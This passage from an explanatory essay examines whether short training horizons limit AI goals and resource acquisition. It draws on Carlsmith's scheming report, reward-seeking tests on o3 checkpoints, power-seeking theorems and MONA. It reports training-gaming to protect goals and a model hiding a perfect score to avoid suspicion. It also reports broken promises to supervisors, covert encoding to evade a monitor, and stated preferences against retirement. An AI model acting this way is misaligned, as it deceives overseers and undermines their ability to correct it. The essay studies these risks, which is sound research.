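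Which of them is right depends on the training environment. Suppose that on the last step of a run, the robot vacuum cleaner can either suck up one more unit of dirt or push open a door, which would give it three extra units on the first step of the next run. If it applies γ = 0.9 across the boundary between runs, it values opening the door at 2.7 units and does so. Training counts the lost unit but not the three gained, so gradient descent makes this choice less likely, as Dai expected.

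Now suppose somebody closes all the doors between runs. The robot has no reason to push them open at the end of a run, so caring about later runs never reduces the dirt it collects, and training doesn't correct it. If its owner later uses it in a house where doors stay open, it may start giving up dirt today for more dirt tomorrow.

The effect could be much larger for a language model, because developers usually train at γ = 1. A model that kept this discount factor beyond the episode would give full weight to all later outcomes, however distant.

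Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, added in the same discussion that most algorithms in common use are known to converge at least roughly on maximising reward per episode. But that result only describes what the algorithm selects for. The robot in the house with closed doors could earn the highest possible reward in every episode and still have goals that extend to the next one.

### Two meanings of "episode"

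Carlsmith examines the question at length in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, which asks whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training penalises the model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can reflect anything that happens after the last one.

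A language model can have an incentive to look beyond the next token, even if we call the prediction of a single token an episode. As Carlsmith points out, training adjusts the computation at one token to help with later ones as well, which makes the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one. Selection among whole agents can also lengthen it, as population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma.

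Discounting makes it unclear where the incentivized episode ends. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has 0.003% of its full weight. Training penalises an agent for ignoring that reward, but probably too weakly to make any difference.

A commenter on Carlsmith's text objects that the incentivized episode is a confused concept, so some of his conclusions about how likely longer-term goals are don't follow. The commenter grants that the implications may be small if Carlsmith only has to replace "impossible by definition" with "rare".

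In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. A basic policy-gradient algorithm teaches it to take the 1. Monday's choice changes Tuesday's reward and therefore Tuesday's update, so the updates are causally sensitive to consequences a day later. Yet training never penalises the agent for ignoring Tuesday when it acts on Monday. Carlsmith uses both causal sensitivity and penalties to explain what the incentivized episode is, but in this example they imply different episode lengths. He says the sensitivity must be *direct*, which may be meant to exclude this case, but he doesn't define the word precisely.

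Carlsmith admits that a precise definition is tricky. In another awkward case, a supervisor might predict an action's consequences and reward it immediately. If the predictions were perfect, the updates would be the same as if the supervisor had waited to see what happened. He counts only consequences that have occurred by the time of the update. On that definition, a model can have a goal that reaches beyond the episode because its developers deliberately rewarded it for pursuing one.

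The objection makes it harder to say where an episode ends, but it doesn't refute the main argument. In the house with closed doors, everyone would agree that training doesn't push the robot to care about the next run or to stop caring about it.

### Why a longer goal might survive

Carlsmith's main example is a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn to want coins in the next ten minutes, or coins over all time. Unless the model gets a chance to trade coins now for coins later, either goal leads it to collect coins as fast as it can, so both earn the same reward.

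Such chances may be rare. Suppose the model normally collects 50 coins and, in one episode out of 1,000, can give up one coin to get five after the ten minutes are over. The longer-term goal then lowers its average reward by 0.001 coins per episode, or 0.002%. Carlsmith says training has "slack" when it can leave in place a goal that earns slightly less than the maximum. Even if training corrects the trade, the model may keep the goal and learn only to refuse trades of that kind.

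Slack explains how a longer goal could survive, but not why a model would acquire one. The most common explanation is that a goal without a time limit is simpler, because the limit would be an extra condition for the model to learn. For example, a model that gets five minutes for each maths problem may come to want the problem solved, and Carlsmith argues that nothing in that goal makes the solution stop mattering after five minutes.

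This argument favours goals with no time limit over goals with one, but it doesn't favour long limits over short ones. Carlsmith himself doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month". Some goals also end with the episode without an explicit limit, because they concern the qualities of the model's own actions. A model that wants to give an honest answer, for example, has succeeded or failed once it has answered, and it need not care what the answer leads to. Simplicity therefore supports longer-term goals only for models that care about outcomes in the world, such as coins or solved problems.

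Even if a model does learn a time limit, its goals may still extend past the episode. Carlsmith suggests that a model might measure time in its own units, such as simulated steps or clicks. An assistant that always had 100 clicks per task in training might learn to care about whatever it can achieve in 100 clicks. If it later worked at one click a day, its goals would extend more than three months ahead. The AppWorld agents could have a similar problem, because their discount factor was applied per turn.

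Humans are an example of agents whose goals can extend further in time than the process that produced them. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions in a trillion years. Carlsmith points out that some people nevertheless try to influence the future that far ahead.

The example proves that such goals are possible, but not that they are common. Evolution also differs from training with resets because a parent's actions affect the survival of children and grandchildren, so natural selection could directly favour some concern for later generations. Nothing in the ten-minute coin task would give a model a similar starting point.

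Many people with very long-term goals arrived at them by reflecting on their values. A model might likewise start with a mix of habits and impulses that favour collecting coins, and later decide that it really wants the most coins over all time. Carlsmith is sceptical of relying on this comparison, because many people do demanding intellectual work without reflecting in this way, and those who do reflect often choose short-term goals.

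*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that long-term goals may gradually displace short-term ones in a model that has both, because short-term goals give the model less reason to preserve them for the future. The essay adds that this isn't certain, because changing its own goals would also have short-term effects that might matter for the model's short-term goals.

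Carlsmith thinks longer training episodes probably make longer-term goals more likely. A model trained in month-long episodes would get more practice at thinking about distant consequences and would predict them better. If it then acquired a goal that reached beyond the month, it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue that goal. He also suspects that such a model is more likely to care about the indefinite future, but says he can't justify this intuition. Training still puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after the episode ends, however long the episode is.

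### Why training might remove it

A longer-term goal becomes a disadvantage in training as soon as the model gives up reward to pursue it. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. Even if the letter makes a solution more likely in the long run, the model gets no reward, and training makes such letters less likely. Just thinking about the next century could also reduce the model's reward, because it takes time away from the problem.

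Developers don't have to wait for such conflicts to come up by chance. They can offer the coin-collecting model fewer coins now in return for more coins after the episode, and train it not to accept. This should work while the model doesn't know that it is in training. Once it does know, it may refuse the offer to protect its goal:

| What the model wants | Ordinary training episode | Offer during training: fewer coins now, more after the episode | Same offer after training |
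| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coins in the next ten minutes | Collects coins | Refuses | Refuses |
| Coins over all time, unaware of training | Collects coins | Accepts, and training corrects this | Accepts, unless training has changed its goal |
| Coins over all time, aware of training | Collects coins | Refuses, so that training won't change its goal | Accepts if it believes training is over |

The first and third models make the same choices during training. An observer who estimated a revealed discount from those choices would wrongly conclude that the third model, like the first, gives no weight to coins after the episode. The example also assumes that the third model believes refusing will preserve its goal.

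Redwood Research gives a reason why the third kind of model might not last. Such a model behaves well only because this serves its long-term goal, so it needs some way of checking whether good behaviour is still the best strategy. During training it always is, so the check never changes the model's behaviour and may disappear, leaving a model whose goal is simply to do well in training. This, too, is a conjecture about what networks retain.

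Gradient descent might also create a longer-term goal because such a goal leads to good behaviour in training. Suppose a model has a curiosity that looks only a short way ahead and sometimes distracts it from its task. If the curiosity extended far into the future, the model might do its task perfectly for now in order to satisfy its curiosity later, and it would earn more reward. But gradient descent has to make this change through tiny steps that each improve the reward. Carlsmith isn't sure it can, because extending the curiosity slightly may give the model no reason to behave better. He compares the model to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to the man's brain would make him devoted to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule the process out, since intuitions about what small steps can achieve have misled people before, for instance about the evolution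 of eyes.

Dai's argument for myopia also depends on whether small training steps can shorten a network's planning horizon. If the network has a single adjustable horizon, and each small reduction raises reward, gradient descent should keep shortening it. That may not happen if the network's concern for the future comes from many separate habits, with no single horizon to adjust, or if that concern never lowers reward in training.

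### What experiments on language models have measured

A model's learned goal might also be reward itself. Redwood Research distinguishes a model whose goal is a high reward for the whole episode from one whose goal is a high return for its current action. The return is a discounted sum, so the second model would discount future reward by the training discount factor. With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, as in most language-model training, both models would behave the same way.

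Neither model has goals beyond the episode, but both need some idea of when it ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, so an episode needn't match a single conversation or task. Work from many conversations belongs to one episode if a single reward covers it, and a model that gets a separate reward for finding mistakes in its own work starts a new episode when it checks that work. A model that took its entire deployment to be one episode could therefore plan very far ahead without having any goals beyond the episode.

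A model can also seek reward as a means to something later, for example to avoid changes to its goals. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test that detects reward-seeking of either kind. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The test has three steps:

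1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. It writes a second set with the preferences swapped.
2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on each set. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but never how an AI behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate an example.
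3. Both copies do the same task. If they follow the grader's supposed preference in each case, the model is seeking reward.

The second authority is needed because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users share the grader's preference, and follow it to satisfy them.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering. This training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model must first promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

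| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late checkpoint usually followed the grader's preference over its developers'. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In 14 further tests about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model on average followed the grader's preference more often as training went on. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents.

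These experiments show that beliefs about the grader can change a model's behavior, and that those beliefs had more influence late in this training run than early. Højmark and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning tends to increase reward-seeking. That is plausible, but they studied one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests give the inference some support, because both followed the grader more than their original versions did.

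None of this shows that o3 had goals beyond the episode. A model whose only goal was a high score on the current task would produce the same figures, and Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of reward-seeking. Some of their tasks could have provided more direct evidence. In one, the model can edit a script that is about to shut it down, and in another, it can sabotage the training of its replacement. But the researchers used these tasks only to measure coding style and did not score whether the model interfered.

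Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) for its Claude Mythos model describes a case, which Højmark and colleagues also recount, that looks more like a sacrifice for a later benefit. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But if the model expected the check to affect its grade, it understood the check as part of the episode, and its choice doesn't imply a goal that extends beyond the episode.

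Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* reports that some existing models have shown possible preferences against being retired or for continuing to publish on a blog. These preferences concern events after the episode, but a model could have learned to express them from human writing, as it could with preferences about money, and it gives up nothing by stating them. It would be stronger evidence if a model repeatedly gave up reward on its current task to avoid retirement.

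Researchers could also adapt the contrastive method to look for such goals. They would train one copy of a model on documents stating that the grader's verdict determines whether developers change the model's goals, and another on documents stating that the verdict has no effect after the episode. If the model's only goal is a high score, both copies should try equally hard to score well. If it seeks reward to protect a goal that extends beyond the episode, the second copy should try less hard. The test would work only if the copies believed the documents, and Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise implanted beliefs and hide their real preferences.

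## Short training horizons as a limit on acquiring resources

Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, so an agent may gather them even if nobody rewards it for doing so. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Gathering resources usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later, so developers might hope to restrain an agent by training it with a short horizon.

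### When a resource is worth its cost

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has one chance to fit a wider brush. It would give up one unit of dirt now and collect an extra r units on every later step. If the task goes on indefinitely, the extra dirt is worth

γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ).

The brush is worth fitting if r exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which equals the discount rate. At γ = 0, the extra dirt is worth nothing and the robot never fits the brush. The last column below shows the threshold if the brush needs wearing in and the extra dirt starts only 50 steps later.

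| γ | Smallest return per step that pays | Steps needed to earn back the cost at that return | Smallest return if it starts after 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1 | No realistic return is enough |
| 0.9 | 11% | 9 | about 1,940% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 99 | 1.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 999 | 0.11% |

At γ = 0.99, an agent that fully inherited its training discount would still acquire any resource that, in fewer than 99 steps, produced as much reward as the agent gave up to get it. Many whole tasks take fewer than 99 steps when each step is a conversational turn or a tool call, so the discount would restrain an agent doing them very little. It would restrain a motor controller that acts 100 times a second much more, because 99 steps then last about one second.

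Most language-model training uses γ = 1, so the only limit on the horizon is the end of the episode. An agent with 50 turns should give up reward on the first turn to acquire a resource if the resource returns more than about 2% of that reward on each of the other 49. With ten turns left, the resource has to return more than 10% per turn, and on the last turn there are no later turns in which to recover the reward.

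All these thresholds apply only when getting the resource means giving up some immediate reward. If the robot passes a spare battery and can pick it up without losing any, it should do so at any γ above 0. At γ = 0 it is indifferent, so training neither encourages nor discourages picking up the battery.

An experimenter could use the threshold to measure an agent's revealed discount, by offering the same resource at different rates of return. An agent that accepts 5% per step and refuses 4% behaves as if its γ were between 0.952 and 0.962. (It would have to understand the offer, since an agent with poor foresight might refuse both.)

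### The discount factor in theorems about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study which actions are best for most reward functions in a given environment. They measure how much power a state s gives an agent by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

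V*(s) is the highest discounted return the agent can get starting in s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't influence it. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average reward per step.

Suppose each place in a house gives the robot a reward between 0 and 1 per step, with all values equally likely. A robot stuck in one place can expect an average reward of 1/2 per step, and one that can stay in the better of two places can expect 2/3, whatever the discount factor γ. If the second place is on a slope, so that the robot can visit it for only one step at a time, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.65 at γ = 0.1 and 0.59 at γ = 0.9. At the low discount factor, temporary access to the second place is therefore worth almost as much as permanent access (0.65 compared with 0.67).

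When γ = 0 and rewards follow the same distribution everywhere, a door to a dead end is as likely to be the best choice as a door to a large hall.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every γ. If one action leaves the agent with a matching copy of all the options that a second action would leave, and possibly more, then under some further conditions the first action is best for at least as many reward functions as the second. They count the reward functions made by rearranging any one function's rewards among the states in every possible way. A low γ therefore doesn't reverse the tendency to keep options open, but the count doesn't show how much immediate reward an agent would give up to do so. The investment threshold depends on that amount and rises steeply as γ falls.

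The broader results apply at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Suppose the robot could end up permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off. If the ten rewards are all different, being switched off is the best outcome in a tenth of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. An agent that doesn't discount would avoid shutdown in the other nine tenths. According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, the first version of the theorems covered only agents of this kind.

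Thornley, Roman and colleagues address shutdown in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025) with a "discounted reward" that shrinks each time an agent repeats a trajectory length, so that the agent learns to choose at random between shorter and longer trajectories. This discount does not depend on delay, and their experiments use a separate time discount of γ = 0.95.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do show that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. This result doesn't establish how close γ must be, or that the action would be optimal there.

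Experiments by Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, also link power to the planning horizon. Instrumental value was more concentrated for agents with long horizons than for agents with shorter ones. *Summary of the sequence*, which reviews these experiments, adds that two agents with unrelated goals tended to compete by default.

The 2019 theorems describe agents that have found the best policy for their reward and γ, but trained agents often haven't. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore considers a wider range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience. The counting also weights all assignments of rewards equally, although designers try to choose good ones.

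*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but predicts little about an agent whose final goals are unknown. The idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gaining that much power would presumably take a long time, so a short horizon might weaken the incentive to seek power most in these same agents.

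These arguments concern time preference. Limiting an agent's *lookahead depth* would be a poor substitute for training it to value near-term reward. A patient agent that can compute only a few steps ahead may still gather resources as a rule of thumb, because it can't foresee which ones it will need.

### Foresight built into the reward

A low γ in the training code also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to ignore the future, because the reward itself may contain a forecast. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this to speed up learning. They start with a guess h(s′) of how much discounted reward the agent can collect from the next state s′ onwards, and train with

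new discount factor = λγ

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ·h(s′).

Here r is the ordinary reward and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, nothing changes. At λ = 0, the agent learns only from the immediate result of each action, which now includes the forecast. Planning with a lower γ, as Jiang and colleagues do, corresponds to setting h to zero everywhere, so nothing replaces the rewards that the lower γ discounts.

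If the forecast is perfect, an agent trained at any λ learns the policy that is best at the original γ. For example, the robot can collect one unit of dirt now or two units from the rug ten steps later. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, the first move towards the rug brings no dirt, but the state it leads to is worth 2 × 0.99⁹ = 1.83. The new reward for that move is 0.99 × 1.83 = 1.81, compared with 1 for the nearby dirt, so the robot heads for the rug even though its training discount is 0.

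The investment threshold changes in the same way. A wider brush raises the value of the next state by r/(1 − γ), so the new reward for fitting it is γr/(1 − γ) minus the unit of dirt lost. With γ = 0.99 in the forecast, a robot trained at γ = 0 fits any brush that returns more than about 1% of that unit per step.

The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. For example, adding the same amount to every state's forecast doesn't change the agent's choice, which depends only on the differences between states. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten squares where the best policy at γ = 0.9 always goes right, accepting a loss on the way. Training at 0.45 without a forecast produced a short-sighted policy. Adding a forecast based on the reward a randomly moving agent earns restored the best policy at the same discount factor. A forecast based on the short-sighted policy failed to restore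 it, even though that policy earns more from the starting square than random movement does.

They also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with forecasts from an engineer's formula or from earlier data. The method generally sped up learning, but the gain was minor in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount without a forecast brought no further improvement. In the task where they varied λ, the best setting was near 0.95. If the original γ were 0.99, that setting would shorten the discount horizon from 100 steps to 17. Someone who saw only the lower discount factor would badly underestimate how far ahead the training signal reached.

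### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested with boxes and a camera, uses a forecast in the reward to improve safety. Training credits each action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is formally similar to the method of Cheng and colleagues. The important difference is that MONA's approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

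MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several actions to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. An early action may look harmless but make it easier to cheat later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces the early action even if no human understands the connection. MONA reinforces the early action only if it looks good to the overseer at the time.

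Two of the three test environments use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps. In the first environment, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are valid and correct, but not directly on whether they are thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

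In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality covertly in the rewritten text. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score barely changed and was about as high as a model can get without using nationality.

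In the third environment, only agents with longer optimisation horizons learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also added noise to the approval to make it less accurate. The noisier the approval was, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without any cheating.

These results show that myopic training can remove the incentive to prepare for later cheating, but its success also depends on the overseer. Trivial tests can be correct too, yet the myopic model didn't write them. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, MONA co-author David Lindner said he thought this was mainly because the language model grading the tests slightly preferred thorough ones. If the grader had rated both kinds equally, training would not have changed the model's initial tendency. Similarly,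 if an agent already tends to collect access rights it doesn't need, myopic training would correct this only if collecting them reduced its reward or approval.

### What the method costs and what it leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval would lead MONA to the best far-sighted policy. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. In practice, overseers will miss some good strategies. They give the example of a surprising but brilliant move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts didn't foresee its value.

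Lindner is more optimistic about research assistants. He says he often recognises a good research proposal that he wouldn't have come up with himself, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. He acknowledges that the project didn't achieve a realistic demonstration, which leaves the loss in performance largely unknown. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, and developed it for much more capable ones.

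The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model can write code that simply returns the expected answer to each test. The length of a step therefore matters a lot. If an agent works for an hour before the overseer evaluates it, training at γ = 0 still fully rewards acquiring a resource that is useful within that hour. Lindner recommends using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. He also says the usual training of chatbots on human ratings already resembles MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time.

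Developers can also credit each action only with the rewards from a fixed number of steps. However, those rewards also depend on later actions, each trained on rewards up to its own, later cutoff, so Farquhar and colleagues say the overall effect is hard to predict.

A short training horizon does not guarantee that an agent won't acquire resources, even when a myopic agent is perfectly optimised. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. The first agent gets lucky, because the choice with the better immediate reward also leads to the better long-term result. A myopic agent could likewise start gathering resources if doing so happened to earn the most immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think myopic agents are very unlikely to stumble on such elaborate schemes.

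### Short-sighted agents and borrowed foresight

If an overseer who discounts future dirt collection at γ = 0.99 approves of the wider brush, a robot trained with MONA fits it, and an onlooker would infer that the robot is patient. If the overseer sees no use for a spare battery that would help just as much, the same robot leaves the battery behind and looks impatient. The discount factor inferred from the robot's choices differs between the two cases because it reflects the overseer's opinion of each resource.

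The robot may have learned only which actions win approval, in which case it relies on the overseer's foresight and need not care about later outcomes itself. Or it may have learned to value clean floors in the long run, since this would lead to much the same behaviour wherever the overseer judges well. Farquhar and colleagues accept that myopically trained agents can have policies that work over long periods, just as models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs.

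To tell the two kinds of robot apart, an experimenter could offer the robot a resource that would clearly help later but that the overseer would clearly reject. A robot that cares only about approval should refuse it, whereas one that cares about clean floors might take it. Accurate approval would make the second kind harder to detect during training, because the two kinds would behave alike more often.

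An overseer's foresight can also reintroduce the problem that MONA is meant to prevent. Filan raises an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. A human overseer who judges an action by imagining its consequences may imagine a good result and overlook the harmful way the agent would bring it about. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner agrees that such a policy could earn full approval but thinks training is unlikely to produce it, because the early steps of a harmful plan will usually look strange to the overseer.

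That reply seems weaker for general-purpose resources. An overseer can easily see that a larger budget would help an agent finish a project, without knowing everything the agent might do with the money. Asking for the budget doesn't look strange either. Filan considers MONA most dangerous in cases like this, where the overseer correctly foresees the benefit but not the means. An overseer could reduce the risk by approving a resource only for a stated use and withdrawing it afterwards.

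### Conditions for a short horizon to restrain an agent

Suppose developers train an agent to manage a shop, with γ = 0.9 and one step per day. Extra storage would cost $100 and add $5 a day to profits. If the agent has inherited its training discount, it values those added profits at $45, so it doesn't buy the storage. If the storage added $12 a day, the agent would value the profits at $108 and buy it. The training discount therefore restrains only purchases that have an upfront cost and pay off slowly.

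The limit also depends on the agent measuring time as its developers expect. If it learned to discount per action and the owner later lets it act only once a month, the storage adds about $150 per step and is worth $1,350 to the agent. The reward must not include a forecast either. An owner who scores each day's work partly on how well it prepares the shop for the coming year would teach the agent to buy the storage, whatever γ is. Training many agents and keeping the one with the highest annual profit could have the same effect, and so could a learned goal that extends beyond the training episodes.

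Lowering γ to 0 would rule out every purchase that reduces today's profit, as long as the other conditions hold. It would also stop the agent from ordering goods to sell tomorrow, so the shop would soon run out of stock. The owner could fix this by rewarding sensible orders in advance, as in MONA. What the agent buys would then depend on which purchases the owner approves.
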